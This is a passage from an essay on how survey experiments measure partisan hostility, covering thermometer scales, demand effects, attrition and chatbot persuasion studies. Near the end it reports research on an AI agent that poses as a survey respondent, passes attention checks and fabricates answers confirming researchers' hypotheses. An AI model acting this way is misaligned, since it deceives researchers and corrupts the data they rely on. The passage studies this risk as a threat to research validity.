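The second term is zero only if the treatment doesn't change how people use the scale. If a week without insults improves people's mood so that they rate everyone 2 degrees higher, the experiment will show a 2-degree rise in warmth toward the other party, even though nobody's opinion of that party has improved. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, give the formal requirement that the treatment be unrelated to the error in each measure. Randomization does not guarantee this, so researchers have to assume it or test it.

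A change in the range people use is harder to spot. Suppose someone feels 30 degrees toward the other party and 80 toward their own, and answers

Y = 50 + r(A − 50).

When r = 1, the ratings match the person's feelings. If the treatment lowers r to 0.9, the ratings become 32 and 77, and the gap shrinks from 50 degrees to 45. The person looks less polarized but has only become more reluctant to give extreme ratings.

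That is close to what Stray and colleagues found in their six-month feed experiment, where people warmed slightly to the other party and cooled slightly toward their own. A fall in r from 1 to 0.963 would narrow a 40-degree gap by the 1.48 degrees they measured. But they also found that general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points, which counts against this explanation. Americans' average answers about trust lie fairly near the midpoint, so compressing them would hardly move the average. Something besides scale use probably changed, though it may not explain the thermometer result.

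Researchers could check whether the treatment changes how people use the scale by asking everyone to rate something the treatment shouldn't affect, such as a fictional person described in two sentences. If treated people rate that person differently from untreated people, their use of the scale has changed.

Fu and Green recommend measuring the same attitude in several ways. They write measure j as

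Yⱼ = λⱼη + εⱼ,

where η is the attitude, λⱼ converts it into the units of that measure, and εⱼ is error. Suppose a team has a thermometer rating (Y₁), the number of cents a person gives to a supporter of the other party (Y₂), and a question about friendship (Y₃). The team can estimate how many cents correspond to one degree in two ways. It can divide the treatment's effect on giving by its effect on the thermometer, or it can calculate

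Cov(Y₃, Y₂) / Cov(Y₃, Y₁),

which compares how strongly the friendship answers go along with giving and with warmth. If the treatment changes only the attitude and the three errors are unrelated, the two estimates should agree apart from chance. If the second method gives 0.4 cents per degree, a treatment that adds 2 degrees should also add 0.8 cents. If it adds nothing, at least one assumption is wrong, and a change in scale use is an obvious suspect. The method would struggle to detect an error that shifts all the measures together, as a wish to please the researchers might.

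### Round numbers and the bottom of the scale

The traditional ANES card had descriptions beside only nine temperatures, such as 60 and 85, and answers cluster on those and other round numbers. This rounding adds little noise. If people round to the nearest 10 degrees, the rounding error has a variance of about 10² / 12 ≈ 8, compared with 625 for the answers themselves at an SD of 25. But rounding does change what a small effect consists of. When everyone answers in steps of 10, an average warming of 2 degrees could mean that one person in five moved up a step and nobody else moved. For the questions they placed inside feeds, Piccardi and colleagues hid the number, labeled only 0, 50 and 100, and left the slider empty at the start, so that people would not anchor on a particular figure.

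A bigger problem is that many people already choose 0, the bottom of the scale. Tyler and Iyengar (2023) report in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* that the share of partisans who gave the other party a 0 rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 40 percent in 2020. These people can't give a lower rating, and they may still choose 0 if their contempt softens a little. If 40 percent of an experiment's participants cannot register a small change, an average shift of 2 degrees across the whole sample implies a shift of 2 / 0.6 ≈ 3.3 degrees among the rest. Random assignment gives both groups the same share of people at 0, but a treatment that slightly softens only the most hostile people could still have no visible effect.

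### Politicians or neighbors

A thermometer question usually names "Democrats" or "the Republican Party" and leaves people to decide whom that means. In 2019 the political scientists James Druckman and Matthew Levendusky showed that many people think of the other party's politicians, whom they like less than its ordinary voters. *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* (Druckman, Klar and colleagues, 2022) found that vague questions exaggerate hostility by encouraging people to rely on inaccurate stereotypes of the other side. Neither problem biases an experiment by itself, because the treatment and control groups answer the same question.

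A treatment that changes who comes to mind is another matter. Suppose someone feels 20 degrees toward the other party's politicians and 45 toward its voters, and their answer is a weighted average of the two. If politicians get 60 percent of the weight, the answer is

0.60 × 20 + 0.40 × 45 = 30.

If their weight falls to 52 percent, it becomes

0.52 × 20 + 0.48 × 45 = 32.

The rating has risen by 2 degrees, about as much as in the experiment on X, while the person feels the same as before about both groups. A feed with fewer posts about combative politicians could plausibly have this effect. Thinking of a neighbor rather than a senator on hearing the word "Republicans" may well be an improvement, but it is different from liking the senator more, and there is little reason to expect it to change votes in the same way. Asking separately about politicians and ordinary voters would take one extra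 question and would distinguish the two cases.

### The survey behind the trend

Much of the worry about American polarization is based on the ANES thermometer. The average gap between people's ratings of the two parties grew from 24 degrees in 1980 to 51 in 2020, almost entirely because people came to dislike the other party more. Tyler and Iyengar examined whether the survey itself had caused some of this growth.

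The ANES has more strong partisans than the General Social Survey (GSS), a broader study of American life with far fewer political questions, perhaps because a long survey about politics attracts them. This accounts for little of the growth in the gap since 1978, which fell only from 30.9 degrees to 29.3 when Tyler and Iyengar gave strong partisans the same weight as in the GSS. They also compared the two samples directly, using 1,164 people from the GSS who answered the ANES questions after the 2020 election. Partisans of similar strength in the two samples rated the presidential candidates about equally far apart.

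Answering dozens of political questions might also make people more hostile just before they reach the thermometer. To test this, Tyler and Iyengar had 1,000 people spend 10 to 12 minutes answering questions about either politics or consumer matters, such as phones and food. The estimated gap was 2.7 degrees smaller in the politics group, with a standard error of 3.0. There was no sign that the political questions widened the gap, although the data are consistent with an increase of up to about 3 degrees.

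Tyler and Iyengar conclude that the ANES's shift away from face-to-face interviews exaggerated the growth in dislike, but that the growth is real. The ANES interviewed everyone face to face before 2012, added online questionnaires in 2012 and 2016, and dropped face-to-face interviews in 2020 because of the pandemic. Tyler and Iyengar don't claim that the online answers are worse, and people may be franker without an interviewer in the room.

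These problems largely cancel out within an experiment, because participants normally all answer in the same mode and are assigned to groups at random. An unusual sample can still respond unusually strongly or weakly to the treatment, but it will not create a difference between the groups if the treatment has no effect. The survey's history matters much more when researchers use its trend over time to judge how large an effect is.

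### Degrees as years

Small thermometer effects look larger when expressed as years of polarization. Researchers divide the effect by the average yearly change in national surveys, a practice Piccardi and colleagues describe as common. The practice has spread to chatbot studies. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 500 partisans talk for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party, and reported warming equivalent to eight years of polarization. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar figure.

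| Experiment | Quantity | Change (degrees) | Reported years | Implied degrees per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | Warmth toward the other party | +2.11 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | Warmth toward the other party | −2.48 | 3.6 | 0.69 |
| Stray and colleagues | Gap between the parties | −1.5 | About 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Voelkel and colleagues, average treatment | Dislike of the other party | −5.0 | About 8 | 0.6 |
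| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth toward the other party | +4.3 | 8 | 0.54 |

The conversion from degrees to years depends on the years and the question a team chooses. At the rate Piccardi and colleagues used, the chatbot's 4.3 degrees would equal six years instead of eight. In Tyler and Iyengar's figures, the party gap grew by 27 degrees in 40 years, or about 0.68 a year, while the gap between ratings of the two presidential candidates grew by 35 degrees, or about 0.88 a year. Correcting the trend for survey mode would make every treatment effect look larger. If 5 of the 27 degrees came from the move online, the true rate would be 0.55 a year, and the 2.11 degrees would equal 3.8 years instead of 3.1, although the effect on participants would be the same.

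A more serious problem is that the gap can shrink in a way that has little to do with the trend. People's warmth toward their own party barely changed over those decades, so the national gap grew almost entirely because they became colder toward the other party. In the six-month experiment, warming to the other party made up only about 0.7 of the 1.5 degrees, or about 1.2 years of the trend at 0.6 degrees a year. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the disagreeing bot from the participant's own party narrowed the gap by 3.1 degrees, or about five years of polarization at the same rate, but 2.3 of those degrees came from people liking their own party less.

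Between 2000 and 2020, the share of partisans who gave the other party a 0 grew by about 1.6 percentage points a year. A treatment that undid three typical years of this change should lower the share of zeros by nearly 5 points. Researchers could easily report that number alongside the average. The same rise in the average could instead come from people who were already lukewarm, which would be a different kind of change.

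A brief shift can match a long-term trend in size without having the same causes. The decades of growing dislike coincided with changes in the parties, the media and where people live, and a week of browsing changes none of these. In another experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, Democrats who had talked with a Republican chatbot rated Republicans 12 degrees warmer than people who had chatted about cats and dogs. By the conversion used for the first experiment, ten minutes of chatting reversed about 23 years of growing hostility. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a new sample, most of the effect disappeared within a week.

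The conversion helps a reader who doesn't know whether 2 degrees is a lot. It would mislead much less if researchers gave the degrees first, named the quantity, and avoided words such as "reversing."

### Hostility and democratic norms

The trend worries people mainly because of what hostile partisans might do. In a Hoover Institution essay, the political scientist Morris Fiorina (2024) quotes several alarming descriptions of partisan hatred and remarks that it is surprising so many voters "dare to leave their houses on Election Day." It is fair to ask whether a low rating predicts hostile behavior.

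In surveys, thermometer ratings correlate with views about democracy, but the direction depends on who holds power. Jon Kingzette, Druckman and others reported in 2021 that in 2019, under a Republican president, more polarized Republicans tended to oppose constitutional protections, while more polarized Democrats tended to support them. In 2012, under a Democratic president, the pattern was reversed. The researchers argue that polarized people follow their party's leaders, who favor limits on power more when the other party holds it. This supports the view that hostility can erode democratic norms, but it also means that a given number of degrees on the thermometer doesn't correspond to a fixed level of support for those norms.

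These are only comparisons between people. In a 2023 paper, David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood tried to isolate the effect of warmth by changing it directly. In their main technique, participants played a game for money with a partner from one of the parties, and the researchers varied how generously the partner behaved. They then asked about political outcomes that affective polarization supposedly influences, including democratic norms, cooperation between the parties in Congress, and whether people hold their own politicians to account. The treatments changed how people felt about the other side but had no detectable effect on those outcomes.

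In another 2023 paper, a team led by Jan Voelkel reached a similar result with 8,385 participants and three established treatments: correcting mistaken beliefs about the other party, reminding people of friendships across party lines, and showing political leaders getting along. All three reduced hostility, but the team found no convincing evidence that they reduced support for partisan violence or undemocratic candidates.

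These experiments are strong evidence against a quick causal link from warmth to democratic attitudes, but weaker evidence about the effects of a lifetime of hostility. A generous partner may improve someone's opinion of ordinary voters without changing their opinion of the politicians they vote against. Hostility might also affect democratic attitudes slowly, by leading voters to reward candidates who promise to fight, and an experiment that lasts one sitting would miss that effect.

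### Twenty-five treatments at once

A megastudy tests many treatments in a single experiment, with the same outcomes and the same population, so that researchers can compare them fairly. Voelkel and colleagues invited ideas for improving Americans' attitudes toward each other and toward democracy, received 252, and chose 25. Most were short texts, videos or exercises. They randomly assigned 32,059 Democrats and Republicans from online panels to one of these or to a comparison group, and measured eight outcomes on scales from 0 to 100. (Piccardi and colleagues later used the same eight attitudes to identify hostile posts on X.)

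Of the 25 treatments, 23 significantly reduced partisan animosity, which the researchers measured by combining the thermometer with a small money game. The most effective treatment, a video of people with opposing politics getting along, reduced it by 10.5 points. But only six treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, and only five reduced support for partisan violence.

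Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 treatments, so they could examine whether those that most reduced animosity also most improved the other attitudes. The intervals below use the same formula as those for the petition experiments.

| Other outcome | Correlation with effects on animosity | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of people in general | 0.73 | 0.47 to 0.87 |
| Reluctance to have contact with the other party's supporters | 0.71 | 0.44 to 0.86 |
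| Opposition to cooperation between the parties | 0.60 | 0.27 to 0.80 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.56 | 0.21 to 0.78 |
| Biased evaluation of political facts | 0.45 | 0.07 to 0.72 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 0.25 | −0.16 to 0.59 |
| Support for partisan violence | −0.02 | −0.41 to 0.38 |

Animosity is therefore a reasonable surrogate for other social attitudes but a poor one for attitudes toward violence. The six-month feed experiment fits this pattern well, in that the party gap narrowed, general trust rose, and support for violence did not detectably change. This is only one experiment, but its treatments and setting were completely different from those in the earlier studies.

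Before they knew the results, academics who study polarization predicted correlations of 0.46 for both undemocratic practices and violence. The data clearly contradict the prediction for violence, but less clearly the one for undemocratic practices, where the interval includes 0.46. Noise also pulls the correlation for violence toward zero. About 1,000 people saw each treatment, so the standard error was up to 0.7 points, and most of the effects on support for violence were smaller than 1.6 points. The comparison group averaged only 10.8 on that scale, so support for violence could not fall much.

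A team that relied on a thermometer could be badly misled. In one treatment, participants read that the media profit from division and that most Americans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of conflict. Animosity fell by 10.2 points, the second-largest reduction of any treatment, but support for undemocratic practices rose. Two other treatments had the same two effects. A video about the collapse of democracy in other countries was among the best treatments at reducing support for undemocratic practices, but it increased support for partisan violence, mainly among the most conservative Republicans.

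The result that best supports using the thermometer is the one on support for undemocratic candidates, because voting is how most citizens could punish a politician who breaks the rules. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that people who dislike the other party less are more willing to abandon an undemocratic candidate from their own, and that earlier experiments missed this link because their effects on animosity were too small. Only the four treatments that reduced animosity most, by 9 points or more, also significantly reduced support for such candidates. A 2-degree change in a feed experiment is less than a quarter of that size. If the relationship is roughly proportional, the feed's effect on candidate support would be far too small for any experiment so far to detect. The two treatments that most reduced that support also did not work mainly through animosity.

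### Choices with something at stake

The thermometer's best result as a predictor comes from the money game, in which participants received 50 cents to divide with a stranger who supported the other party. People in the comparison group gave away 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised this by an average of 2.2 cents. Across the 25 treatments, the correlation between effects on the thermometer and effects on giving was 0.83, with an approximate interval of 0.65 to 0.92. An earlier working paper on the same experiment, Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues (2022), *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans’ Democratic Attitudes*, reports that 22 of the 25 treatments improved ratings and 22 increased giving.

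This is a much closer match than the petition experiments found between support for a cause and signing its petition, probably because the game and the question are so similar. Both measure how someone feels about an unnamed supporter of the other party, with little at stake, a few minutes after the treatment. The result makes it hard to dismiss thermometer changes as differences in scale use, since someone who has only started avoiding extreme numbers has no reason to give more money. It is less informative about how people treat acquaintances from the other party.

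Outside such games, there is good evidence that partisanship affects behavior. In a 2015 study by Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood, about four in five partisans choosing between two fictional students for a scholarship picked the one who shared their party. Karen Gift and Thomas Gift sent résumés to employers in a mostly Democratic county and a mostly Republican one. Résumés that indicated a tie to the locally unpopular party got fewer responses than those that showed no party affiliation. Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues also cite research finding that partisan hostility shortens family conversations on holidays and discourages romance across party lines.

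Researchers often cite such findings in support of the thermometer, but the findings mostly show that a party label changes how people treat someone. That effect alone doesn't show that people with colder ratings discriminate more, much less that a treatment that warms ratings would reduce discrimination. To show the latter, a researcher has to change people's feelings and then observe how they behave.

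Lira Luttges and colleagues measured willingness to talk to opponents, which matters more in politics than a few cents do. They had 1,069 partisans chat either about immigration with a bot from the other party or about cats and dogs with an ordinary bot. Everyone then chose between talking to a real supporter of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for three minutes, and had to go through with the choice. Among those who had talked with the partisan bot, 67 percent chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of the others (odds ratio 1.33, interval 1.04 to 1.71). The estimate is imprecise, and practice may explain some of the difference, since the partisan-bot group had just had a similar conversation.

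### Additions and alternatives

Recent proposals mostly call for researchers to be clearer about which feeling they want to measure. *Measuring affective polarization* (2026), a review in the journal *Political Psychology*, finds that results can change substantially with seemingly minor decisions, such as whether people rate committed activists or ordinary voters, and whether they answer an interviewer or fill in the survey alone. It recommends choosing the measure to suit the research question. For example, a team studying friendships should ask about ordinary people, while one studying elections has more reason to ask about politicians.

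The gap between a respondent's ratings of the two parties is probably the measure that most needs to be broken into its parts. Bankert and Zingher (2026), in *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?*, point to growing recognition that strong attachment to one's own party does not always bring hostility to the other, and examine the relationship with three established measures, including the thermometer. If attachment and hostility can vary separately, the gap alone doesn't show which of them a treatment changed. Researchers need both ratings to calculate the gap, so they can report both without collecting more data.

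*Beyond Valence* raises a different objection, that thermometers measure only how positive or negative a feeling is. Two people may both answer 20 degrees, one out of anger and the other out of fear, and we have no reason to expect them to act alike. This objection is especially relevant to feed experiments, because the posts that researchers demote are often written to make people angry. Piccardi and colleagues asked about anger and sadness as well as warmth.

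Lira Luttges and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't use degrees. They repeatedly offered people a choice between three minutes of conversation with a supporter of the other party and some number of minutes contemplating death, adjusting the number until each person was indifferent. People were indifferent at an average of 9.65 minutes when the partner was human and 5.06 when it was an AI. Unlike degrees, minutes are the same size for everyone, although people surely differ in how much they mind thinking about death.

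## Whether answers change without attitudes changing

A participant can give a warmer rating without feeling any warmer. Someone who works out that the researchers hope a calmer feed will reduce hostility may move the slider up a little to be helpful. Psychologists have worried about such demand effects since at least 1962, when Martin Orne argued that people in experiments try to be "good subjects" who confirm the hypothesis.

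### How a demand effect arises

For a demand effect to occur, a participant has to guess what the researchers hope to find, want to help them, and be able to adjust the answer in the right direction. Most participants see only one version of the treatment, so they have to imagine the other to know what the researchers are comparing. Many don't care whether the hypothesis is right, and a few do the opposite of what they think the researchers want.

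In a typical chatbot persuasion experiment, people state an opinion, a chatbot argues against it for several minutes, and the survey asks for the opinion again. Participants can easily guess the aim and see that an answer a few points closer to the chatbot's side would help the researchers. Guessing the aim is much harder in feed experiments, because nobody tells participants which posts are missing.

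Participants' wish to help the researchers biases the result only if it affects the two groups differently. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) gives an example. Without that wish, a person with $10 to share would give a stranger $4 whether or not the stranger knew about the choice. But when the stranger knows, the person guesses that the researchers want generosity and gives $5. When the stranger doesn't know, the person guesses that they want selfishness and gives nothing. The experiment shows a difference of $5, although the true effect is zero.

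### Telling participants the hypothesis

Researchers can look for demand effects by telling some participants what result they expect and seeing whether the results get stronger. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) did this with five published experiments, repeated in online surveys of more than 12,000 people. In one, people read about a white supremacist group's planned rally, with or without an emphasis on free speech. The others tested whether partisans prefer news from friendly outlets, whether Americans are less willing to attack a democracy, whether people turn against welfare after reading about a lazy recipient, and whether a job applicant's apparent race affects the chance of an interview.

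Before each experiment, a random subset of participants received a hint about the hypothesis or a full statement of it. In one of the five surveys, the researchers gave different participants opposite predictions. Someone who already prefers friendly news will confirm the usual prediction even without trying to help the researchers, but only someone trying to help would switch to hostile news because the researchers expected it.

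Knowing the hypothesis did not make the effects larger. In the only borderline result, informed people were slightly less likely to confirm the prediction about news, and this didn't recur in the second news experiment. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, the bonus increased the effect in the experiment on attacking a democracy by 14 percentage points and the effect in the welfare experiment by 5, the latter borderline significant. The bonus had no detectable effect among people from the survey company Qualtrics, or on average across all the experiments.

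Gaurav Sood offered a less comforting explanation in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Mummolo and Peterson had asked participants to pick each experiment's hypothesis from a list afterward. About a third of those who were given no information chose correctly. Stating the hypothesis outright raised that share by only 14 percentage points in the rally experiment and 19 in the first news experiment. Sood notes that most of the increases in the Qualtrics samples were below 10 points.

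Stating the hypothesis can affect only respondents who notice it, just as canvassing can affect only people who are home. If stating it makes an additional 14 percent of respondents aware of the hypothesis, and each of them shifts their answer by 10 points to help confirm it, the average answer moves by only 1.4 points. A 10-point demand effect among attentive respondents could easily have gone unnoticed.

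Sood accepts that the experiments answer a narrower question, whether clear but not very prominent cues matter in an ordinary online survey. Apparently they don't matter much, and inattention may be part of the reason. But someone who has just spent nine minutes replying to a chatbot is very unlikely to have missed which side it argued for. The bonus result also suggests that attentive people can adjust their answers when they have a reason to, so the respondents in most surveys may not do so simply because they have no reason.

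Mummolo and Peterson also tested whether effects differ among people who guess the hypothesis unaided. In surveys with two experiments, the second experiment's effect was 6 points larger on a 100-point scale among respondents who had guessed the purpose of the first than among those who had not, though the difference was not statistically significant. About 38 percent of the sample had guessed it. If demand caused the whole difference, it would inflate the average effect by 0.38 × 6 ≈ 2.3 points.

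Mummolo and Peterson call this a conservative assumption and conclude that demand is unlikely to distort results much, except in studies that look for very small effects. The feed experiments look for effects that small. An error of 2.3 points would hardly matter to a persuasion experiment that finds a shift of 9 or 14 points, but it is as large as the whole effect of demoting hostile posts on X. The error could also be larger, about 5 points, given the statistical uncertainty around the 6 points.

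A later preprint, *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), comes closer to the attitude scales in AI research because one of its experiments tested an intervention on attitudes toward a group. Across the three experiments, which had 2,254 participants in total, stating the hypothesis significantly changed what people thought the study was about, but there was no evidence that it changed their answers. This partly answers Sood, because participants took in at least some of the information.

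### Putting limits on the error

The method of de Quidt and colleagues takes a different approach, which is to push answers deliberately in both directions and see how far they go. Suppose that people with an ordinary feed rate the other party at 30 degrees and people with a calmer feed rate it at 32. The researchers tell some people in each group that they expect high ratings, and others that they expect low ones:

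| | Told to expect low ratings | No hint | Told to expect high ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| Calmer feed | 30 | 32 | 34 |

Subtracting the ordinary feed's high figure from the calmer feed's low one gives the smallest effect consistent with these answers, 30 − 32 = −2. Subtracting the ordinary feed's low figure from the calmer feed's high one gives the largest, 34 − 28 = 6. The true effect should therefore lie between −2 and 6 degrees, so demand could account for the whole 2-degree difference. If a chatbot had moved answers by 10 points, the same sensitivity to hints would give limits of 6 and 14, and demand could not account for the whole effect.

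This works under two assumptions. Asking for higher answers must not lower them on average, and any hidden pressure already in the experiment must be no stronger than the hints. The first seems safe, since only about 5 percent of participants moved in the opposite direction to the one requested. The second is more likely to hold with stronger hints, but these also widen the limits.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth tested two wordings on standard economic tasks, such as sharing money or working for pay, in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants. The strong wording told people that they would "do us a favor" by choosing a higher or lower action than they normally would. People asked to go higher and people asked to go lower differed by 0.25 to 1 SD. The weak wording only told people what the researchers expected, and produced gaps of about 0.1 to 0.3 SD. In the version published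 in the *American Economic Review* (2018), the gaps averaged 0.13 SD, and they conclude that typical demand effects are probably modest.

What counts as modest depends on the effect being measured. If answers in an AI experiment were as sensitive as that average, and the natural answer lay midway between the limits, each measured effect could be wrong by up to 0.13 SD in either direction.

| Treatment | Measured effect (SD) | Limits with a sensitivity of 0.13 SD |
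|---|---|---|
| A week of fewer hostile posts on X | 0.08 | −0.05 to 0.21 |
| Eight weeks of covert chatbot argument | 0.034 | −0.10 to 0.16 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 0.23 to 0.49 |

These limits are rough, because they use a figure from economic tasks and leave out sampling error. They are also pessimistic for the first two experiments, because they assume that the treated and comparison groups felt pressure in opposite directions, which is difficult when people don't know which group they are in. But they show that a demand effect too small to threaten the research on open persuasion could still account for all of the effects found in the feed and covert experiments.

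Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether an "ill-intentioned" researcher could overturn well-known findings by asking one group, as a favor, to respond in one direction and the other group to respond in the opposite direction. They ran the test on 236 students and on larger samples from two online platforms, Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

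The real effects persisted despite the researchers' requests. For example, people tend to overvalue lottery tickets with a small chance of winning, and students asked to bid low still paid an average of about 74 cents too much for a one-in-ten chance of $10. But when the true effect should be zero, the opposing requests did create a false one in the larger online samples. Winichakul and colleagues call this a "knife-edge" case, but it is closer to the normal case in research on feeds, because the effects are near zero and the samples run to thousands.

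*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), the most recent assessment, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects, that bounding works well where doubts remain, and that the evidence so far suggests a limited threat. Good design usually includes hiding the hypothesis. Researchers can do this in a feed experiment but not in one on open persuasion, because the treatment is an argument for one of the answers.

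It is also uncertain how far the evidence applies beyond short surveys and economic games. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found little difference between real and hypothetical payments in the games, even though real money might be expected to keep people honest. This finding makes it easier to apply their results to opinion questions.

The length of AI experiments is harder to allow for. Participants in the X study got an email every evening reminding them to check their feeds, and they answered a question about the other party roughly once a day. That much contact gives people more chances to guess the aim than a single questionnaire does, and may make them feel more loyal to the researchers. But keeping up a false answer for weeks takes more effort than giving it once. None of these demand studies tested an experiment that lasted for weeks, so we have to judge the size of the problem there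 largely without direct evidence.

### What participants noticed

Two of the AI experiments asked participants what they had noticed. At the end of the X study, Piccardi and colleagues asked an open question, "Did the Chrome extension affect your experience on Twitter/X in any way?" Nearly everyone answered, and 74.2 percent said they had noticed no effect. The share was similar in all four groups (72.9 to 76.4 percent). About 4 percent thought they had seen more political posts, but they were spread evenly across the groups and had probably noticed the election campaign.

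The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict from these comments which group each person had been in. In both experiments, it scored around 50 percent, about what random guessing would give. But most of the comments were as short as "No," so they contained little information the model could use.

These results make it unlikely that people knew their feeds were calmer and adjusted their ratings to match. Many participants could still have guessed that the study was about political hostility, because the initial survey took about 20 minutes and asked about the other party, political violence and undemocratic candidates. But the comparison groups answered the same questions, and if guessing affected both groups' ratings equally, the effect cancels out when they are compared.

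Answers to the questions inside the feed are a little more likely to have changed without attitudes changing. In the demotion experiment, untreated participants saw these questions just after a hostile post, while treated participants saw them in the same place without the post. Someone asked to rate Republicans right after reading an attack on them might have inferred a connection. This could have inflated the in-feed effect of 3.24 degrees, but probably not the effect of 2.11 degrees in the final survey, which people answered the day after the experiment ended.

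In the covert-chatbot experiment, Velez and colleagues asked participants whether they felt the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument raised agreement that it was by 0.13 SD compared with the unmodified chatbot. The open conversation raised this agreement by 1.55 SD and ratings of bias by 1.28 SD compared with a chat about autumn.

The covert figure rules out widespread detection, but a minority may still have noticed. It is equivalent to 0.13 points on the five-point scale, about the rise we would see if one person in fifteen moved up two steps and nobody else moved. If each of those people had then shifted their views on basic income by half an SD to please the researchers, the average would have risen by 0.5 / 15 ≈ 0.033 SD, the entire covert effect. There is no particular reason to think this happened, and people who notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade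 them may well resist, but a small number of obliging participants could produce an effect of this size.

The figure for the open conversation shows that people understood what the chatbot was doing, which is only the first step of a demand effect, but not that they wanted to help. They rated the conversation as a whole 0.45 SD less favorably than the other participants rated the chat about autumn. That does not suggest they were eager to help, although they might have wanted to please the researchers rather than the chatbot.

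The comparison of AI models with human persuaders offers better evidence. All the persuaders argued openly for one side, so participants should have felt roughly the same pressure to agree with each of them. Human persuaders drawn from the public shifted opinion by 4.7 points, and the AI models shifted it by 13.9. Even if demand effects explained all 4.7 points, about 9 points of the AI models' effect would remain. This assumes that longer, more forceful arguments don't create more pressure to agree, and they may. Still, politeness seems unlikely to account for most of the effect of open persuasion.

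### People who leave before the final survey

Attrition can change a group's average even if nobody's answer changes. Suppose both groups would average 30 degrees if everyone stayed, but a tenth of the treated group, all of whom would have answered 10, leave because the new feed irritates them. The average among those who stay is (30 − 0.1 × 10) / 0.9 ≈ 32.2 degrees. The treated group would then appear 2.2 degrees warmer than the control group, a slightly larger difference than the real result on X.

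Equal dropout rates don't rule this out, because a treatment could drive away the most hostile people while an equal number of calmer people leave the comparison group out of boredom. Researchers also check whether the same kinds of people left each group. In the X study, about 1,000 people began the demotion experiment and 727 finished. Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that either the dropout rate (p = 0.38) or the kinds of people who left (p = 0.34) depended on the treatment.

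With about 500 people in each group, such a test could miss a difference of 5 percentage points in the dropout rate. In the example above, a difference that size would make attitudes appear to warm by about 1 degree. The researchers' analysis reduces this risk by adjusting for each person's rating before the experiment, so losing people who were already cold toward the other party introduces little bias. Bias would remain only if those who left would have *changed* differently from those who stayed.

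Velez and colleagues have the stronger case. Response rates to their final survey were 81.2, 81.2 and 81.3 percent in the three groups, and a test using 20 characteristics found no difference in who responded (p = 0.56). They had also committed in advance to reweighting the answers if either test showed a problem. Conclusions from a study like the four-week ChatGPT trial, which lost more than 60 percent of its participants, would depend much more on the part of the assumption that can't be tested.

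### Answers written by AI

A survey can also record a change of attitude in someone who never read the questions, if an AI agent answered them. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an agent he built to complete online surveys. It kept a consistent persona, remembered its earlier answers and passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that confirmed it.

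Westwood showed what is possible but did not measure how many answers already come from machines. Partial use of AI is clearly common. When Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed participants on an online research platform, 34 percent said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions.

The effect on an experiment depends on what the AI does with the treatment. Let f be the share of answers that AI writes, τ the true effect on people and b the shift in the AI's answers. The measured effect is

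(1 − f)τ + fb.

If 5 percent of answers come from an AI that the treatment doesn't affect, the experiment measures a true effect of 2 points as 1.9, a small error. If the chatbot's arguments instead shift the AI's answers by 20 points, the measured effect becomes 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 points. In that case, the experiment would find a shift of 1 point even if the true effect were zero.

The earlier, reassuring results on demand effects came from human samples in 2017 and 2018 and may not apply to an online panel where AI gives some of the answers. Mummolo and Peterson's participants may have failed to confirm hypotheses because they weren't reading closely or didn't care. An AI agent reads everything and can easily shift its answers, so it could be the "good subject" that Orne described.

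One-off survey experiments are probably the most exposed, because an agent can carry out the whole conversation and then answer the questions about it. A bot farm would find it harder to pass for the participants in the X study, who needed an account with a suitably political feed and had to use it for ten days. Velez and colleagues went further in 2026, recruiting from state voter files and sending each voter a single-use code, which makes it hard for one person to enroll many times. But real voters could still have had an AI fill in the questionnaires and hold the ten chatbot conversations a week that they were paid for. Attention checks would not prevent this, since the agent does well on them.

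### Safeguards

Many chatbot experiments give the comparison group a placebo conversation, such as Velez and colleagues' chat about autumn. This equalizes the time people spend, their fatigue and the novelty of talking to a machine, but not their knowledge of the study's aim, because only one group talks to a chatbot that argues for a policy. A stricter placebo would be a chatbot that states its side and then gives only empty arguments. Participants would then know what the researchers were testing without having heard a good reason to change their minds.

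Researchers can also separate the survey from the treatment. Mummolo and Peterson describe several ways researchers have hidden a study's purpose. In one, researchers put the information they were testing in a letter to the editor of a newspaper, and in another they told participants that a study of racial attitudes was about "people and places in the news." Velez and colleagues asked about basic income in weekly surveys that also covered other policies and participants' opinions of AI systems. An AI study could go further by having an apparently unrelated team send the final questionnaire, though an ethics board would have to consider the added deception.

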